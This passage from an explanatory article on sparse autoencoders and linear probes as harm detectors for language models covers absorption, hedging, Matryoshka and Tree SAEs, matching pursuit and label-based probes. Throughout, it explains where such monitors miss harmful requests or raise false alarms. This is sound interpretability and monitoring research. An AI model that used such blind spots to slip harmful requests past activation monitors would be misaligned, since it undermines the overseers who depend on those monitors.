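A stronger penalty does not help with features that rarely occur together, because the latent then takes in a negative amount of the other feature, which never makes it fire more often. Hedging can therefore cause missed cases as well as false alarms. For example, if harmful requests rarely looked like homework questions in the training data, a hedged harm latent might fire less on a harmful request phrased as homework.

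| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Harm latent's encoder direction | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ + tf₂ |
| Harm latent's decoder direction | f₁ | f₁ + tf₂ |
| Typical error | Silence on poisoning requests | Activity on harmless text about poison |

Hedging also changes the decoder, so it affects edits. Subtracting the hedged latent's decoder direction would remove some of the poison topic along with the harm.

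To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most had tracked the "rel" attribute, which web pages use for these and other links.

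#### Balancing the levels

Absorption and hedging push the harm latent's encoder in opposite directions. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed making the two cancel by giving each level of a Matryoshka SAE its own weight, β_m:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \beta_m \left( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

This is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE when every β_m equals 1 and a standard SAE when all but the last equal 0.

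In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. With the best compromise weight, the parent latent was slightly hedged towards the most common child and slightly absorbed by the rarest. A harm latent with the same pattern would give some false alarms on the most common topics and fire more weakly on the rarest kinds of harm.

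On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with five levels and weighted each level at a fixed fraction of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, classification with few latents and one of the two removal tests, and their absorption score stayed good. SAEs with heavier inner levels did better on the other removal test, a result they could not explain.

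This modest improvement is probably worth having. Bussmann and colleagues instead weighted each level by the number of latents it added and found worse absorption than with equal weights. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate balance for each latent, but left this to future work.

### SAEs with parents and children built in

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not record which latent belongs under which. Other designs make these relationships explicit. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each top-level latent its own small SAE with 16 or 64 low-level latents. The small SAE runs only if the top-level latent fires, and it keeps at most one low-level latent active. For example, one top-level latent fired on text about marriage, and its low-level latents included ones for divorce and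 engagement. A second loss term, weighted 0.1, trains the top level to reconstruct the activation on its own.

On Gemma 2 2B, the design showed less absorption in the first-letter test than standard TopK SAEs, and absorption increased more slowly with width. Its latents were also more consistent across languages, which matters for a monitor that has to work in more than one. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE, where 16 would mean no overlap. A difference of 8.4 is still large for texts with the same meaning.

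The rule that a child can't fire without its parent doesn't rule out absorption, because it constrains only a latent's own children. If "poison" sits under "chemicals" instead of "harm", it can fire while the harm latent is inactive, and it can still carry the harm direction. Poison arguably belongs under both, but this design gives each low-level latent only one parent. Bussmann and colleagues met the same problem when they drew trees of latents from SAEs of different sizes. Some latents matched several parents, so they kept only the closest parent for each to make the diagram readable.

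#### Tree SAEs and weakly active parents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several levels. Each latent below the top level can have a parent, and its activation is set to zero whenever its parent's is zero. The loss includes the reconstruction error after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand training steps, the method moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

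In tests on GPT-2 small using SAEs with about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs had much less first-letter absorption than TopK SAEs and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed activations better than both. Their main drawback was that many latents never fired.

Cao and colleagues also found that a parent can fire every time its child does even when the two are unrelated in meaning. One latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were more specific time latents, but a third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fired on those words, but only weakly.

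This is a serious problem for a threshold-based alarm. If a harm latent fires at only 0.01 on poisoning requests, that is enough to let the "poison" latent through the gate and satisfy the SAE's rule, but an alarm set at 0.6 does not go off. Grandien and colleagues found a milder version of this failure, soft absorption, in image models.

Cao and colleagues added a second requirement to find genuine pairs. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and checked whether the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five closest to the probe's direction. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other types, but some pairs built into the tree still failed.

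### Matching pursuit

Another approach changes how the encoder chooses latents. A standard encoder scores all latents against the same activation at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses them one at a time:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
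3. Find the latent that best matches what remains, and repeat.

If matching pursuit selects the harm latent first on a poisoning request, the remainder is f₂, and it can then select a latent for poison alone. On a toy tree like the one Bussmann and colleagues used, matching pursuit recovered the parents and the relationships among their children, provided the children's directions were not too similar. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption there but pushed the directions of sibling features apart.

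However, the procedure does not prevent absorption. Suppose training has already produced a "poison" latent with the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. It matches the poisoning request with a strength of 1.41, compared with 1 for the harm latent, so the algorithm picks the "poison" latent first. That latent accounts for the entire request, so the harm latent does not fire.

In the GPT-2 comparison by Cao and colleagues, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions of any SAE type but had more absorption than TopK, and its latents were harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues did not claim that matching pursuit is a better SAE in general. They ran most of their own tests on image models, so the GPT-2 result is more relevant to a broad harm latent.

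### Reusing latents from earlier training runs

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* carries a small core of latents from one training run to the next, whereas the methods above start each SAE from scratch. The researchers score each latent in the smallest level by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze the encoder directions of those latents and retrain everything else. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

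New SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. One reason freezing could help is that, according to the proof, absorption requires the harm latent's encoder direction to move from f₁ towards f₁ − δf₂, which a frozen direction can't do. But if a latent already has gaps when the researchers select it, every later SAE will have those gaps too.

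A harm latent might also never enter the core. Each latent's score is its 99th percentile across sampled tokens, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero. A latent for harmful requests could easily fire that rarely in ordinary web text.

A more recent method penalizes inconsistency across samples during training. *C²R* (2026) reports the lowest absorption among the SAEs it compares, and the result held across random seeds, on two training datasets and on a model with about 8 billion parameters. Most of the other methods have been tested less broadly.

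### What these methods don't guarantee

Low absorption doesn't determine which general latents an SAE learns. None of the training objectives uses human categories, so the top level may contain whatever groups most help reconstruct activations. A Matryoshka SAE could have reliable latents for crime reporting, medicine and anger, and none for harmful requests. The pairing of time words with political parties shows that a learned hierarchy can satisfy the formal rule and still be far from sensible.

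The hierarchy may also change from one training run to the next. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful latents across runs or values of L0. In its experiments, few core latents carried over between rounds at a target L0 of 80 or lower, but substantial numbers did at 160 and 320. Even if a latent's encoder direction is frozen, its behaviour can change because its threshold and decoder direction can still change. A developer who has measured a harm latent's recall would therefore need to measure it again after retraining the SAE.

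The inner levels have only a few thousand latents to reconstruct all text, so they tend to learn features that appear often. A general harm latent that rarely fires on the training data may end up in the outermost group, where the method does not prevent other latents in that group from absorbing it. A very rare kind of harm may have no latent at all.

Better training could help here too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a method called BeFOND on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The paper reports that BeFOND detected the rarest features better than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, even after the researchers improved the training of those baselines. This doesn't establish that BeFOND would better detect rare harms in a language model, where there is no known list of features to check against.

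### Training a probe with labels instead

A developer who already knows which concept to detect can avoid most of these problems by training a dense probe. A probe's loss counts errors on labelled examples, so failing to fire on poisoning requests raises the loss whenever the training set contains them, and no sparsity penalty rewards that failure. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks, and dense probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly in Google DeepMind's study. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs lose such comparisons.

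Probes can have gaps too, but these come from the labels. Suppose a developer trains a probe on fraud requests and harmless text, using the difference between the two averages as its direction. The direction is f₁ + f_fraud, scaled to length one, where f_fraud is the direction for fraud. Fraud requests score 1.41 and harmless text scores 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 0.71. A poisoning request also scores 0.71, so the probe can't reliably detect it.

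With ten equally common kinds of harm in the training set, the probe's direction becomes f₁ plus a tenth of each specific direction. A request from an eleventh kind scores 0.95, compared with 1.05 for the kinds in the training set, and both are well above the halfway threshold of 0.52. Varied labels therefore help a probe respond to new kinds of harm, much as Matryoshka training is meant to keep a general latent firing. A developer can check how varied the labels are by looking at the training set.

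Training a probe requires someone to collect labels and decide in advance what counts as harm. A probe also gives a single score, which doesn't show whether fraud, poison or an accidental feature of the text produced it. SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes as their clearest advantage. If an SAE had a specific latent for an unexpected kind of harm, developers could add examples of that harm to the probe's training set, even if the SAE's general harm latent had many gaps.
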